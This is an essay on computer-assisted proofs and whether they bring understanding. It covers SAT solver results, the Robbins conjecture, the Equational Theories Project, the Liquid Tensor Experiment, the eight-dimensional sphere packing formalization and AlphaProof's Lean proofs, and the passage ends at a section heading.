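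The Aperiodical (2015) gives only thin evidence that the computer proof helped Tao find this argument. It inferred from his mention of the SAT result in an example that the result seemed to have guided him. The example is one of several near-counterexamples that he uses to show where the difficulty lies, and Erdős had already recognised the importance of completely multiplicative sequences. According to Scientific American's *Math Whiz Solves a Master's Riddle*, Tao was working on another problem when Uwe Stroinski, a maths teacher, commented on Tao's blog that the problem might be related to Erdős's. Tao submitted the paper less than two weeks later. Kalai (2015), in *The Erdős discrepancy problem has been solved by Terence Tao*, credits Polymath5 and recent advances in number theory.

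At most, the solver supplied long sequences that supported an idea people already had. Anyone can check those sequences without a certificate. The 13-gigabyte refutation seems to have contributed nothing to Tao's proof.

Tao's proof shows that sequences of discrepancy 2 must end, but any explicit limit extracted from it would probably be far too large to be useful. We know that the limit is 1,160 only because of the computation, so the refutation is still needed.

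### Truths that may have no short proof

Heule and Kullmann defend brute force against the complaint that it adds nothing to understanding. They argue that when people need to know whether a railway or a computer chip is safe, knowledge matters more than understanding, as long as they can trust the answer. They also argue that some truths may have no short proof, so insisting on elegance would leave random holes in mathematics.

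They call a statement "alien" if it is short and provable but has only very long proofs. They expect the limit of 1,160 to be alien. Trying every sequence of 1,161 terms would mean checking 2^1161 cases, and nobody can fully explain how solvers avoid most of that work. They class the two-colour theorem for Pythagorean triples as "strongly alien" as long as its only proof is the computation of the exact limit, 7,825. With three colours, they found that any limit is above ten million, and they suspect that nobody may ever know whether one exists. If a limit exists for every number of colours, but each has only its own gigantic proof, the general statement might be true but unprovable in standard set theory.

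These statements may be alien, but nobody has shown that any of them is. That would require a proof that all their proofs are long, and the known results of this kind concern specially constructed statements or weak systems such as resolution. The Erdős problem also shows the risk of concluding too soon that a theorem has no readable proof. For nineteen months, the only known proof that no infinite sequence has discrepancy 2 was a computation. Tao's argument then covered that case and all the others. Exact limits such as 1,160 and 7,825 are better candidates for having no readable proof, since they may well be accidents of arithmetic.

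A computation can show that people's expectations were wrong, so the complaint that nobody learns anything is too strong. Results for longer Pythagorean tuples had led researchers to conjecture that triples have no two-colour limit, but they do have one. Similarly, the puzzle about the numbers up to 9 has a limit of 8 for two colours, and since the 1950s people had conjectured that the limit for five is 196. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) cites a result by Fred Rowley that it is more than 200.

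Learning why a result holds is harder. Heule and Kullmann hope that people will study the structure of solvers' proofs, but say that hardly any research has done so. They suggest starting with the original clauses that a refutation needed. This works well for many hardware designs, where large parts are irrelevant. In colouring problems like those above, a refutation usually needs most of the clauses, so identifying them gives little insight.

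### From solver output to readable arguments

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) describes an attempt to make a refutation readable. The problem is whether a rule for combining voters' rankings into one group ranking can give voters no reason to lie. For five alternatives and two voters, the researchers reduced the formula to a small contradictory set of clauses and wrote a program to turn the refutation into prose. The result runs to more than 20 pages and uses the no-lying condition over 3,000 times. For four alternatives and four voters, they couldn't produce a readable version because the refutation involves thousands of combinations of rankings. An earlier result about voting needed only 13 such combinations, few enough for a compact proof. The paper also provides a formal proof in Isabelle.

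A 20-page list of cases lets people check the reasoning, but it may not give them the main idea. People have had more success understanding a result when a solver finds an example. Researchers in fair division had long asked whether people can always divide indivisible items so that nobody would envy another person's share after any single item is removed from it. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) reports that a SAT solver unexpectedly found a case where this is impossible. The researchers then ran more solver experiments to find patterns in the counterexample, and the main part of their paper explains it in terms people can follow.

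Przybocki and colleagues (2026) argue in *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* that SAT solving should be the first stage of discovery rather than the last. They used solvers, and sometimes code written by a language model, to find small graphs with a particular property. With some guidance towards promising strategies, ChatGPT helped them generalise from these examples, and language models then wrote a proof of the general result with almost no human help. Because such proofs can contain subtle errors, the team considers formalisation more important than ever.

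SAT solvers can also help find a proof that doesn't depend on them. *Structural rigidity in the Erdős-Graham two-set permutation problem* (2026) gives a readable proof that covers infinitely many cases, with no step that relies on a solver. Its main ideas, including a pattern that depends on remainders after division by 8, came from large-scale SAT experiments. Three separate programs tested the written argument on a large but finite range of cases to catch misstated lemmas and bookkeeping mistakes.

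## The Robbins conjecture and other prover discoveries that people later digested

Automated theorem provers search for a proof from axioms without human guidance during the run. In algebra they work with the same kind of equations mathematicians write, and their proofs are often short enough to print. People have digested some of these proofs, meaning they turned a correct but opaque proof into one they can explain, shorten and reuse.

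### Three equations

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that all its laws follow from three equations:

- x + y = y + x
- (x + y) + z = x + (y + z)
- n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

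Every Boolean algebra satisfies this equation, because "x or y" and "x or not y" are both true exactly when x is true. Algebras that satisfy the first two equations and Robbins's became known as Robbins algebras, and the hard problem was whether all of them are Boolean. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, recounts that Robbins and Huntington couldn't find a proof, and that the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on the problem.

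A proof that every Robbins algebra is Boolean cannot assume that "not not x" equals x, or that x + x equals x, since either would already make the algebra Boolean. Robbins's equation also simplifies only expressions that match its own complicated form, so a proof has to lengthen expressions before it can shorten them.

Steve Winker, who learned of the problem in 1979, looked for extra conditions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. He proved that it is enough to have two elements C and D with C + D = C, and that the weaker condition n(C + D) = n(C) is also enough. He wrote both proofs by hand, using insight from prover searches. In a Boolean algebra, "false" can serve as D, since adding it changes nothing. Winker had reduced the problem to finding an element D that acts like a zero on at least one element C.

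His first condition also shows that any counterexample would have to be infinite, so nobody could have found one by trying small cases. In a finite Robbins algebra, the sums x, x + x, x + x + x and so on must eventually repeat. If C is the first sum that recurs and D is what was added to C to reach it again, then C + D = C, so the condition holds.

### Eight days of rewriting

McCune's prover EQP, written at Argonne National Laboratory, assumed that no elements satisfy Winker's second condition and derived equations until it reached a contradiction. Its main operation takes two equations, finds a substitution that makes one side of the first match part of the second, and replaces that part. The two can be copies of the same equation. With its letters exchanged and its sums reordered, Robbins's equation is

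n(n(x + y) + n(n(x) + y)) = y.

Now put x + y in place of x, and n(n(x) + y) in place of y:

n(n(x + y + n(n(x) + y)) + n(n(x + y) + n(n(x) + y))) = n(n(x) + y).

The second long term inside the outer brackets is the left side of the previous equation, so it equals y. This leaves

n(n(x + y + n(n(x) + y)) + y) = n(n(x) + y).

Anyone can check this, but it's hard to see why anyone would want it. Later equations in the proof have negations nested six deep.

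The search needed strict limits because the terms of a sum can come in any order and grouping, so two sums can match in a huge number of ways. Hurd (2004), in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, gives the example of matching x + x + x with y + z + u + v, which produces 1,044,569 substitutions. A rule in EQP kept only 139 of them, at the risk of discarding one that a proof needed. McCune also had EQP discard any equation above a fixed size. EQP found the proof on 10 October 1996, after about eight days and with 30 megabytes of memory. It couldn't write out the proof in full detail, so McCune used the result to guide an older prover, Otter, and a very simple program then checked Otter's proof.

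The version he published, as McCune's page for *Solution of the Robbins Problem* explains, establishes Winker's first condition instead of the second. Written out for Otter, it takes about 40 lines, and the last is

x + x + n(n(x + x + x) + x) = x + x.

So C is x + x, and D is n(n(x + x + x) + x). In a Boolean algebra D would be "not (not x or x)", which is always false.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) argues that in older computer proofs, including this one, the machine "did not propose new ideas" and only computed faster than people. That is a fair description of the method, but the search did produce a formula for C and D, which people had lacked since Winker's reduction. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) stresses that EQP's result settles the conjecture only because of a lemma that a person had proved. Provers later proved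 Winker's lemmas too. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Robbins Algebra Lemmas*, one proof of the second took 608,688 seconds, or about a week.

### Dahn's and Kauffman's versions

Bernd Dahn published a revision of the computer's proof in 1998, and Grabowski (2001), in *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras*, formalised it in the proof assistant Mizar. Dahn's version gives the recurring expression n(n(x) + y) a name, δ(x, y). Robbins's equation then becomes

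δ(x + y, δ(x, y)) = y,

and the equation derived above becomes δ(x + y + δ(x, y), y) = δ(x, y).

A second abbreviation, x₀, stands for δ(x, x), which would be zero in a Boolean algebra. Adding one, two or three copies of x to x₀ gives x₁, x₂ and x₃. Setting y = x in the derived equation gives δ(x₂, x) = x₀, one of 20 short lemmas that replace the long equations.

The proof ends with an argument that a person can remember. Let p be n(x₃) and q be n(x₁ + x₃). Earlier lemmas show that p and q behave alike:

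- n(p + x) = x₀ and n(p + x₀) = x
- n(q + x) = x₀ and n(q + x₀) = x

Put p + x for x and q for y in Robbins's equation:

n(n(p + x + q) + n(n(p + x) + q)) = q.

Since n(p + x) is x₀ and n(x₀ + q) is x, this simplifies to n(n(p + q + x) + x) = q. Swapping p and q leaves the left side unchanged but turns the right side into p. So p = q, which means n(x₃) = n(x₁ + x₃), Winker's second condition.

Kauffman (2001), in *The Robbins problem*, also relied on notation. He rewrote Boolean algebra and the problem in a new notation and used it to fill in the computer's proof so that people could understand it. He argued that a change of notation can matter as much as a change of language, and can give people access to an area that had been accessible only to computers.

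Dahn's ending makes the steps readable and also gives a reason why p and q must be equal. The same argument works for any two elements that satisfy the same four equations. A reader can now outline the whole proof as building something that resembles a zero, showing that it makes two negations equal, and applying Winker's lemma. Being able to give such an outline is one of the abilities by which Avigad judges understanding. But the outline doesn't explain why x₃ and x₁ + x₃ are the right elements to compare, and these choices still look like the product of a search. In a Boolean algebra both equal x, so the proof depends on a distinction that disappears once the theorem is known.

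Nobody seems to have found an independent proof soon after EQP's. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Robbins equation* reports that every proof known in 2000 was based on EQP's. In *Robbins Algebra*, Veroff (2002) used Otter to derive Huntington's equation in a single proof that does not go through Winker's conditions. That proof is tidier as logic, but it leaves out the part of the argument that people understood best.

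### Does a shorter proof explain more?

A quasigroup is a set with a multiplication that can always be undone, meaning that for any a and b, the equations ax = b and ya = b each have exactly one solution. A loop is a quasigroup with an element that acts like 1. Unlike in a group, moving the brackets in a product may change the result, which makes calculation by hand awkward. Michael Kinyon began working on this kind of algebra in 2000. That year he, Kenneth Kunen and J. D. Phillips submitted a paper whose main theorem, obtained with Otter's help, is that a certain class of loops satisfies the Moufang identity, ((xy)x)z = x(y(xz)), which allows brackets to be moved in some products.

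In *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving*, Kinyon (2018) writes that, in his experience, the first proof a prover finds is never simple. The prover keeps a queue of derived equations, picks one at a time, and combines it with those it has already picked. It stops at the first proof it reaches, even if that proof takes detours. To shorten the proof, Kinyon gives its steps back to the prover as hints, and the prover then picks equations that match them as early as it can. This changes the order of the search and usually leads to a different proof.

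He demonstrates the technique on essentially the Moufang theorem. The first proof has 470 steps, and its longest equation has 87 symbols. One round of hints reduces it to 265 steps and another to 236. He then forbids derived equations of more than 48 symbols, which brings the proof down to 192 steps. Tighter limits first produce longer proofs, of 216 and then 205 steps, but he eventually reaches 150.

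Kinyon measures proofs by length because it is easy to count, but he doesn't equate shortness with simplicity. Along the way he gets a proof of 192 steps with equations of up to 41 symbols, and another of 195 steps in which no derived equation has more than 33. He thinks the second may be simpler. Other possible measures of simplicity include the number of separate chains of reasoning and the amount of backward reasoning from the goal. He does not report that anyone found the 150-step proof easier to explain than the first.

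Robert Veroff's proof sketches, a related technique, are closer to how people develop a theory. The user first proves the theorem with an extra assumption, then uses the steps of that proof as hints in the search for a proof without it. Some steps carry over, but those that depended on the assumption must be derived another way or avoided. Comparing the two proofs therefore shows a mathematician where the first relied on the assumption.

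### Twenty-two million implications

In September 2024 Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project, an online collaboration of more than fifty people. It studied magmas, which are sets with one operation, written ⋄, that need not obey any rules. A law is an equation such as x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x, and there are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. The project set out to determine whether each law implies each of the others, a total of 22,028,942 possible implications. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, report that the project had settled all of them by April 2025, with the proofs checked in Lean.

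About 37% of the implications hold. Most of these follow from others, since if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Only 10,657 needed a direct proof, and automated provers could find all of these proofs very quickly. A brute-force search through all operation tables with up to four elements refuted more than 13.6 million of the false implications, and 524 of those tables were enough to do so. The rest required more thought, and perhaps two dozen needed their own delicate constructions. The hardest took several months, and its Lean proof is just over 4,000 lines long.

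Provers helped people with some of these constructions. A counterexample must satisfy one law and break another, and it is easier to build if it also obeys some simplifying rule, such as x ⋄ x = x. A prover can show which rules would make the counterexample impossible, so that people can avoid them. The project also found structures that nobody had studied, including the "weak central groupoids" that satisfy law 1485. Every finite one the participants found has n² or 2n² elements for some whole number n, but they had no proof that this holds for all finite ones.

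Participants rewrote some machine proofs for human readers. One shows that law 1689, x = (y ⋄ x) ⋄ ((x ⋄ z) ⋄ z), holds only when all elements are equal, a fact whose known proofs had all needed a computer. Another case became a public challenge. Law 650 implies law 448:

- Law 650: x = x ⋄ (y ⋄ ((z ⋄ x) ⋄ y))
- Law 448: x = x ⋄ (y ⋄ (z ⋄ (x ⋄ z)))

The prover Vampire proved this in 62 steps, but the proof was unintelligible, and Tao asked for any alternative. Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule (2026), in *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)*, describe a tool that splits a proof into lemmas, reproves each lemma with two provers, and assembles the shortest combination it finds. The tool reduced Vampire's proof to 20 steps.

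Kinyon had already found a 24-step proof, which is longer but proves more. It shows that law 650 forces x = x ⋄ w for every w, so the operation always returns its left input, and law 448 is then obvious. The 20-step proof also contains this stronger fact, though it is easier to miss there. The last few lines of that proof never use what is inside the expression y ⋄ (z ⋄ (x ⋄ z)), so any w could replace it. A reader who notices this understands why law 650 implies law 448 much better than one who has only checked the 20 steps.

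Kondylidou and colleagues also ran their tool on 117 other machine proofs of at least 15 steps and cut their average length from 26.3 steps to 11.4. They call the shorter proofs "arguably easier to understand", but didn't test this on readers. In 2025 other researchers had already trained language models to shorten Lean proofs.

### Why people could digest these proofs

All these proofs were short enough for someone to read in full and look for patterns. The Robbins proof has 40 lines and Vampire's has 62 steps. The Pythagorean SAT certificate, at 200 terabytes, is too long for anyone to study this way.

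Familiar concepts mattered at least as much. Dahn could name n(n(x) + x) and reason about it because it resembled the zero of Boolean algebra. A typical clause in the Pythagorean certificate, by contrast, concerns the colours of a few particular numbers, and nobody has any other use for it.

Somebody also has to want the explanation. The Robbins problem had been open for some sixty years, and Tao publicly asked for a better proof of one implication out of millions. In 2026, mathematicians made a similar effort to understand an AI-generated counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. Most proofs in the Equational Theories Project are short enough to read, averaging 6.6 steps in a sample of 1,431, but few people have any reason to read them. The cases that get written up are mostly ones that somebody cared about, so they can't be used to estimate how often people would succeed if they tried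 to digest machine proofs in general.

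## The Liquid Tensor Experiment, where writing a formal proof produced understanding

The mathematicians in the Liquid Tensor Experiment started from a colleague's proof on paper, unlike the people who made sense of the Robbins proof, who started from a machine's output. They wrote the proof in Lean by hand. Peter Scholze of Bonn had found it with a collaborator, but he came to understand why it worked only while others were formalising it.

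### A theorem that its author did not quite trust

Topology describes which points are close to one another, and it combines badly with algebra. For example, the real numbers can have their usual closeness, or every number can be isolated from the rest. Matching each number with itself pairs up the two versions with nothing left over, so by the usual tests of algebra they should be the same, but they aren't. In 2018 Scholze and Dustin Clausen began developing a replacement for topological spaces called condensed sets, which Quanta compares to infinitely fine dust. In this approach, one gets the interval from 0 to 1 by starting with the set of all infinite decimal expansions and treating pairs such as 0.0999… and 0.1 as equal.

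To do analysis in this setting, they needed to define when a space is complete, meaning roughly that it has no gaps. Their first definition worked well for other number systems but turned the real numbers into zero. Their solution for the reals was liquid vector spaces, which let mathematicians treat much of functional analysis (the study of infinite-dimensional spaces) as algebra and confine the difficult estimates to a single theorem.

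According to that theorem, certain groups, written Extⁱ(M, V), are zero for every i ≥ 1. M is a space of measures, and V is a complete space with an unusual notion of length. Ext¹(M, V) records the ways of gluing M and V into a larger object, other than putting them side by side, and the higher groups record subtler obstructions.

On 5 December 2020, Scholze's *Liquid tensor experiment* challenged people to formalise the proof. He was 99.9% sure of the theorem but thought this was not enough, because others would use it as a black box and might never notice a mistake. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof and believed nobody else had dared to look at its details. Its central statement alternates between "for every" and "there exists" three times over, and the constants have to be chosen in the right order. He also knew he could be persuasive when he was wrong, because top mathematicians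 had once accepted his fatally flawed proof of a well-known conjecture.

Johan Commelin, a mathematician in Freiburg, led the work. Quanta (2021) reports that he had worried people would respond to a finished check by saying they already knew the theorem was true, so he had asked Scholze to publicly vouch for its importance.

The team worked from a blueprint, an informal version of the proof divided into small definitions and lemmas and linked to the Lean code. In places the Lean community's *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* leaves a proof as an exercise, with a note that the proof exists in Lean. By June 2021 the team had reached its first target, which covered the part of the argument Scholze had doubted. The rest took another year, much of it spent on standard algebra that Lean's library lacked, including the definition of the Ext groups. They finished on 14 July 2022. Commelin's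 (2022) draft announcement in the chat thread *blogpost* names 18 people who wrote the formalization and six who gave technical help, besides Scholze. The code had 90,967 lines, with 3,400 lemmas and 2,360 definitions.

### Why the argument works

Scholze's proof makes a detour through series with integer coefficients, although the theorem is about real vector spaces. In the challenge he wondered whether he had taken this route because of his prejudices as a number theorist, and asked whether anyone could prove the theorem directly over the reals. Six months later he wrote in a progress report that he now understood the reason for the detour. The team had needed to formalise some convex geometry, and this made him see that the key step turns a non-convex problem over the reals into a convex problem over the integers.

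A region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The lengths in the theorem involve a power p that can be less than 1. With p = 1/2, the points (x, y) of length at most 1 are those with √|x| + √|y| ≤ 1. This region contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), but at their midpoint (½, ½) the sum is about 1.41, so the region is not convex.

A real number can be written as a sum of terms aₙ/2ⁿ, like a binary expansion in which any whole number can be a digit. The proof measures such a series by adding up |aₙ|rⁿ, where r = (1/2)ᵖ, or about 0.71 when p = 1/2. The power p now affects only the fixed weights rⁿ, so the measure is an ordinary weighted sum of the |aₙ|, and upper bounds on such sums do define convex regions.

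### A resolution replaced by a simpler chain

Formalization also changed how the proof calculates Ext groups. The usual method replaces a group A by a chain of simpler groups. The first, Z[A], consists of formal sums of elements of A, in which [a] + [b] and [a + b] are different things. To recover A, one has to make them equal. So the next group, Z[A²], has a generator [a, b] for every pair, and a map sends it to the difference:

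f₀[a, b] = [a] + [b] − [a + b].

These relations have relations among themselves, which require a third group, and so on. A chain of groups that accounts for all the relations is called a resolution. Scholze's proof used the Breen–Deligne resolution, but the proof that it exists relies on results from homotopy theory that nobody had formalised.

To continue with the main argument, the team listed the properties it needed from the resolution. The Lean community's progress update, *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, lists two. The construction must work in the same way for every group, and applying it to two copies of A must give two copies of the result for A, up to a difference that doesn't affect the calculation. The blueprint calls anything that meets its precise version of these conditions a Breen–Deligne package and states the key technical theorem for every such package.

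Commelin realised that a very simple chain qualifies. Its groups are Z[A], Z[A²], Z[A⁴], Z[A⁸] and so on, and a one-line rule produces each map from the one before. The map after f₀ takes a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), and gives

f₁[a, b, c, d] = [a, b] + [c, d] − [a + c, b + d] − [a, c] − [b, d] + [a + b, c + d].

It takes the rows, subtracts the pair of column totals, subtracts the columns and adds the pair of row totals. Successive maps in a chain must cancel, and applying f₀ to the six terms shows that they do here. The grand total a + b + c + d, for instance, appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

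This chain leaves some relations unaccounted for, so it is not a resolution. But for the groups in this proof, the Lean community's *The MacLane Q'-construction* shows that the leftovers at each stage are built from A in a uniform way. If any of the Ext groups for A were not zero, the first nonzero one would also appear in the calculation for the chain, so it is enough to prove that everything vanishes for the chain. The chain was a known construction of Saunders MacLane's, but the team had not found the lemma that makes it sufficient anywhere in the literature. The new version avoids the homotopy theory, and its maps are explicit enough to write down.

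### Abstraction boundaries

In *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, Commelin and Topaz (2023) explain how this way of working helped. An abstraction boundary separates what an object does from how it is built. The group axioms are a familiar example, since a theorem that uses only the axioms holds for every group. The Breen–Deligne package is another. Once the team had specified what the package had to do, they could look for the simplest object that did it.

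Mathematicians often draw such boundaries on paper, but they can also cross them. They may write that a claim follows "by the proof of" a lemma whose statement is too weak. Lean does not allow this, because after checking a proof it keeps only the fact that the proof is valid. Anything that a later argument needs must be in the statement. In June 2022, for example, Commelin pointed out in *homology of Q'* that the blueprint's formula for the leftovers was not enough, because the proof also needed the formula to be compatible with maps from the group to itself.

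The team used placeholders to write down how the Ext groups should behave before anyone had defined them, so people could start using those properties in other proofs. When the team later extended the definition from single objects to whole chains, arguments that used only the listed properties could stay as they were, and Lean identified the arguments that no longer worked.

Because of the same boundaries, contributors don't have to understand the context of the whole project, which Commelin and Topaz count as an advantage. A team can therefore finish a formal proof without any member understanding all of it. Scholze was unusually well placed to learn from the work because he already knew the whole argument and was answering the team's questions about it.

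The definitions also needed checking. Commelin and Topaz note that dishonest contributors could have defined every Ext group as zero and proved the theorem at once. The final statement depends on several thousand definitions, so the team wrote a much shorter collection of test results for readers. It includes an Ext group with a known non-zero value, which would expose such a false definition.

Scholze reported his insight thirteen months before Lean accepted the complete proof, so it came from the writing, not from the final check. The check gave him the certainty he had asked for. How much of the insight required a proof assistant is less clear. Peter Woit, in *Various Math Items*, recalls suspecting that the challenge was a clever plot to make people work out the details by hand. Woit was wrong to doubt that a computer could check the proof, but a group of experts might well have learned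 something from working on it on paper with its author for eighteen months. The simpler chain is better evidence for Lean's role. On paper, anyone can cite the Breen–Deligne theorem and move on, and so has little reason to ask which of its properties the proof uses.

### What other formalizations taught

Filippo Nuccio, who worked on the experiment, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that formalising by hand improves people's understanding and records it in a form that others can inspect. Published proofs are rarely ready to be formalised. They may be stated at the wrong level of generality, bury the main idea in calculation, or repeat an argument without showing the common pattern. Someone who formalises them has to notice and fix these problems first.

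Other projects give this some support. Hales rebuilt much of his proof of the Kepler conjecture during Flyspeck. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, describes formalising a number theory paper without help from language models and finding many errors, omissions and chances to streamline the argument.

Not every formalisation project changes the mathematics. In *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*, Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026) present their work mainly as an illustration of how clearly a formal language can express a proof. They mention no error or new argument in their abstract. They may still have come to understand the proof better, but that is hard for outsiders to see. As with the other case histories, we can't tell from the successes how often formalising a proof improves understanding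 of it.

### Sphere packing in eight dimensions

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest way to pack equal balls in eight-dimensional space is an arrangement called E₈, which fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown that any function with certain properties gives an upper limit on the density. Viazovska found such a function that gives exactly the density of E₈ as its limit.

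Nobody doubted the sphere packing proof. According to the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, the formalization began in early 2024 because Sidharth Hariharan, an exchange student in Lausanne, wanted to learn the mathematics from Viazovska by formalizing it. Viazovska wrote the first blueprint. Others joined, including Seewoo Lee, and the team adopted Lee's more algebraic proof of the inequalities in the last step.

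Some changes had less to do with insight. The proof integrates along paths in the complex plane, and the exact path usually doesn't matter. In *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) explain that they chose rectangular paths because Mathlib already had the theorem they needed for rectangles.

In late 2025 the company Math, Inc. used its AI system, Gauss, to fill 30 gaps in the code, including an integral that had held the team up for months. Then the company stopped communicating. On 30 January 2026 its chief executive told Hariharan that Gauss had finished the proof. Gauss had worked for five days from the team's blueprint and about 20,000 lines of code, and brought the total to 80,000 lines. A later clean-up reduced this to 60,000.

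The team called the result extraordinary. They gained a complete proof, the path arguments they had been missing, and a general theorem they had planned to prove but did not strictly need. Hariharan and colleagues also think the result confirms the value of their definitions and blueprint, which Gauss used directly. In their accounts, no one credits Gauss's code with a new insight into why Viazovska's proof works.

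Hariharan told Scientific American, in *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, that part of the formalization had been meant as a student's undergraduate thesis. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said that in their excitement the company had not fully considered the consequences. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026), who is Hariharan's doctoral adviser, calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless", since the participants had wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later work. The project's leaders feared that if the company declared the job done, nobody would have a reason to finish that part.

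Gauss also did little of the work that had helped in the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Hariharan and colleagues report that it often repeated an argument where a person would have written a reusable lemma, and introduced many small definitions without the supporting results that would make them useful. They are still investigating how closely its proof follows the one they intended. Hariharan's *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (August 2026) describes the remaining task as "canonising a verification". People are now reading, generalising and reorganising the code, so they may still learn from studying the finished proof rather than from writing it.

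## AI systems that write Lean proofs, from AlphaProof to OpenAI's 2026 releases

Gauss completed the sphere packing formalization from a blueprint that people had written. Other AI systems start from only a formal statement and find the proof themselves. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first to do this at the level of a strong contest student. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), including the hardest. In 2026 OpenAI released proofs of famous research conjectures, with far more Lean code than anyone could read.

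### How AlphaProof learns

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving as a game, as de Moura does, with tactics as the moves. The game ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or time runs out.

A neural network with 3 billion parameters proposes a few tactics for each proof state and estimates how many more the proof will need. A search program tries the tactics in Lean, passes the resulting states back to the network, and spends most of its time on the promising ones. If a tactic splits a goal into several, the search has to prove them all.

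AlphaProof's network first trained on a large body of code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate about 300,000 tactic steps from Mathlib. Next, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove some 80 million Lean statements, which a language model had translated from roughly a million problems. Even an unfaithful translation was usable for practice, because Lean could still check the attempt. Successful attempts became training data. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants and practised on those before returning to the original.

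An attempt succeeds if Lean accepts the proof. Beyond that, the reward favours only short proofs. Each tactic subtracts one point, however much text or computation it contains. When a proof splits into branches, only the longest branch counts, so extra steps in a shorter branch don't lower the reward.

A proof can therefore be short and still leave out the main idea. Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO takes numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1 and asks for a proof that

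(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's solution, which Hubert and colleagues print in their supplement, has two steps. The first uses a standard inequality between averages to show that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second proves the rest with four hints about cubes and `nlinarith`, a tactic that searches for a useful combination of products of known inequalities. A person would write 1 as (a + b + c + d)³, expand it, and compare the terms with those on the left, but this comparison doesn't appear in the Lean script.

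Macbeth (2025) uses automation differently, in slides that compare her solution of a 1983 IMO problem with an AI-generated one. The problem is to show that a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) is never negative when a, b and c are the sides of a triangle. She writes down a sum of three terms like (a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)². None of them can be negative, because any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. Expanding the sum and halving it gives the expression in the problem. A computer can do the expansion, which nobody needs to read, and the written proof still shows the idea. Macbeth finds this style hard for people to write but easy to read, and has not seen many AI-generated Lean proofs that use it.

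### Induction on the number 12

In Problem 2 of the 2024 IMO, contestants had to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. The only solution is a = b = 1.

The human proof in the Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q2* depends on the number ab + 1. Take a = 2 and b = 3, so that ab + 1 = 7. For n = 5, aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a are 35 and 245, both divisible by 7, and the same happens for n = 11, 17, 23 and so on. In general, ab + 1 divides both numbers for infinitely many n. So if their greatest common divisor eventually stops changing, ab + 1 divides its final value, and therefore divides aⁿ + b for every large n. For some of those n, aⁿ leaves remainder 1 when divided by ab + 1, so ab + 1 divides b + 1. This is possible only if a = 1. Exchanging a and b shows that b = 1 as well.

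AlphaProof's proof begins with an induction on the number 12. The mathematician Floris van Doorn described this opening in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), the chat thread that announced the company's results to Lean's users. The proof writes 12 as (10)+2 and starts the induction before introducing any variables. The theorem doesn't mention 12, so the base case is the whole theorem and contains the entire argument. The induction step is then to prove the theorem assuming that the theorem is true. Lean's `assumption` tactic is made for exactly this situation, but AlphaProof used `congr 26`, which compares two expressions piece by piece.

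After reading only the first few lines of the published proofs, Van Doorn wrote, "Those formalized proofs are so incredibly ugly, it's amazing." He could not interpret some individual steps, and he found `(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))` where `u (-a)` would do. He was also impressed that a system taking such steps could still reach a solution. Lean experts added the explanatory comments in the published files because the proofs were hard to follow without them.

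The supplement to the 2025 paper contains similar oddities. One proof, for an integral problem from the 2016 Putnam competition for university students, separately handles the case in which there are no real numbers. It also uses `and` as a variable name.

Kevin Lacker, another participant in the thread, compared the pointless steps to the aimless moves that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played once it was winning. Adam Topaz asked whether the system should be rewarded for shorter proofs. The reward described in 2025 does penalise each tactic, but the penalty for one useless induction is small, and nothing makes the search go back and remove the step.

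Clutter of this kind may not matter much, because it is easy to remove. Jason Rute expected language models to be good at tidying a correct proof, but Jason Gross pointed out that finding a better idea is a different task. Suppose a program proved Fermat's Last Theorem for all numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ by checking every case. Shortening that proof to the length of the real one would be about as hard as proving the theorem.

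Kim Morrison saw a use even for proofs that nobody could follow. Mathematicians often guess that a smaller statement would help with a larger problem, then spend a long time finding out whether it is true. If an incomprehensible system merely confirmed that the statement was true, they would know the guess was worth pursuing.

### From AlphaProof to AlphaProof Nexus

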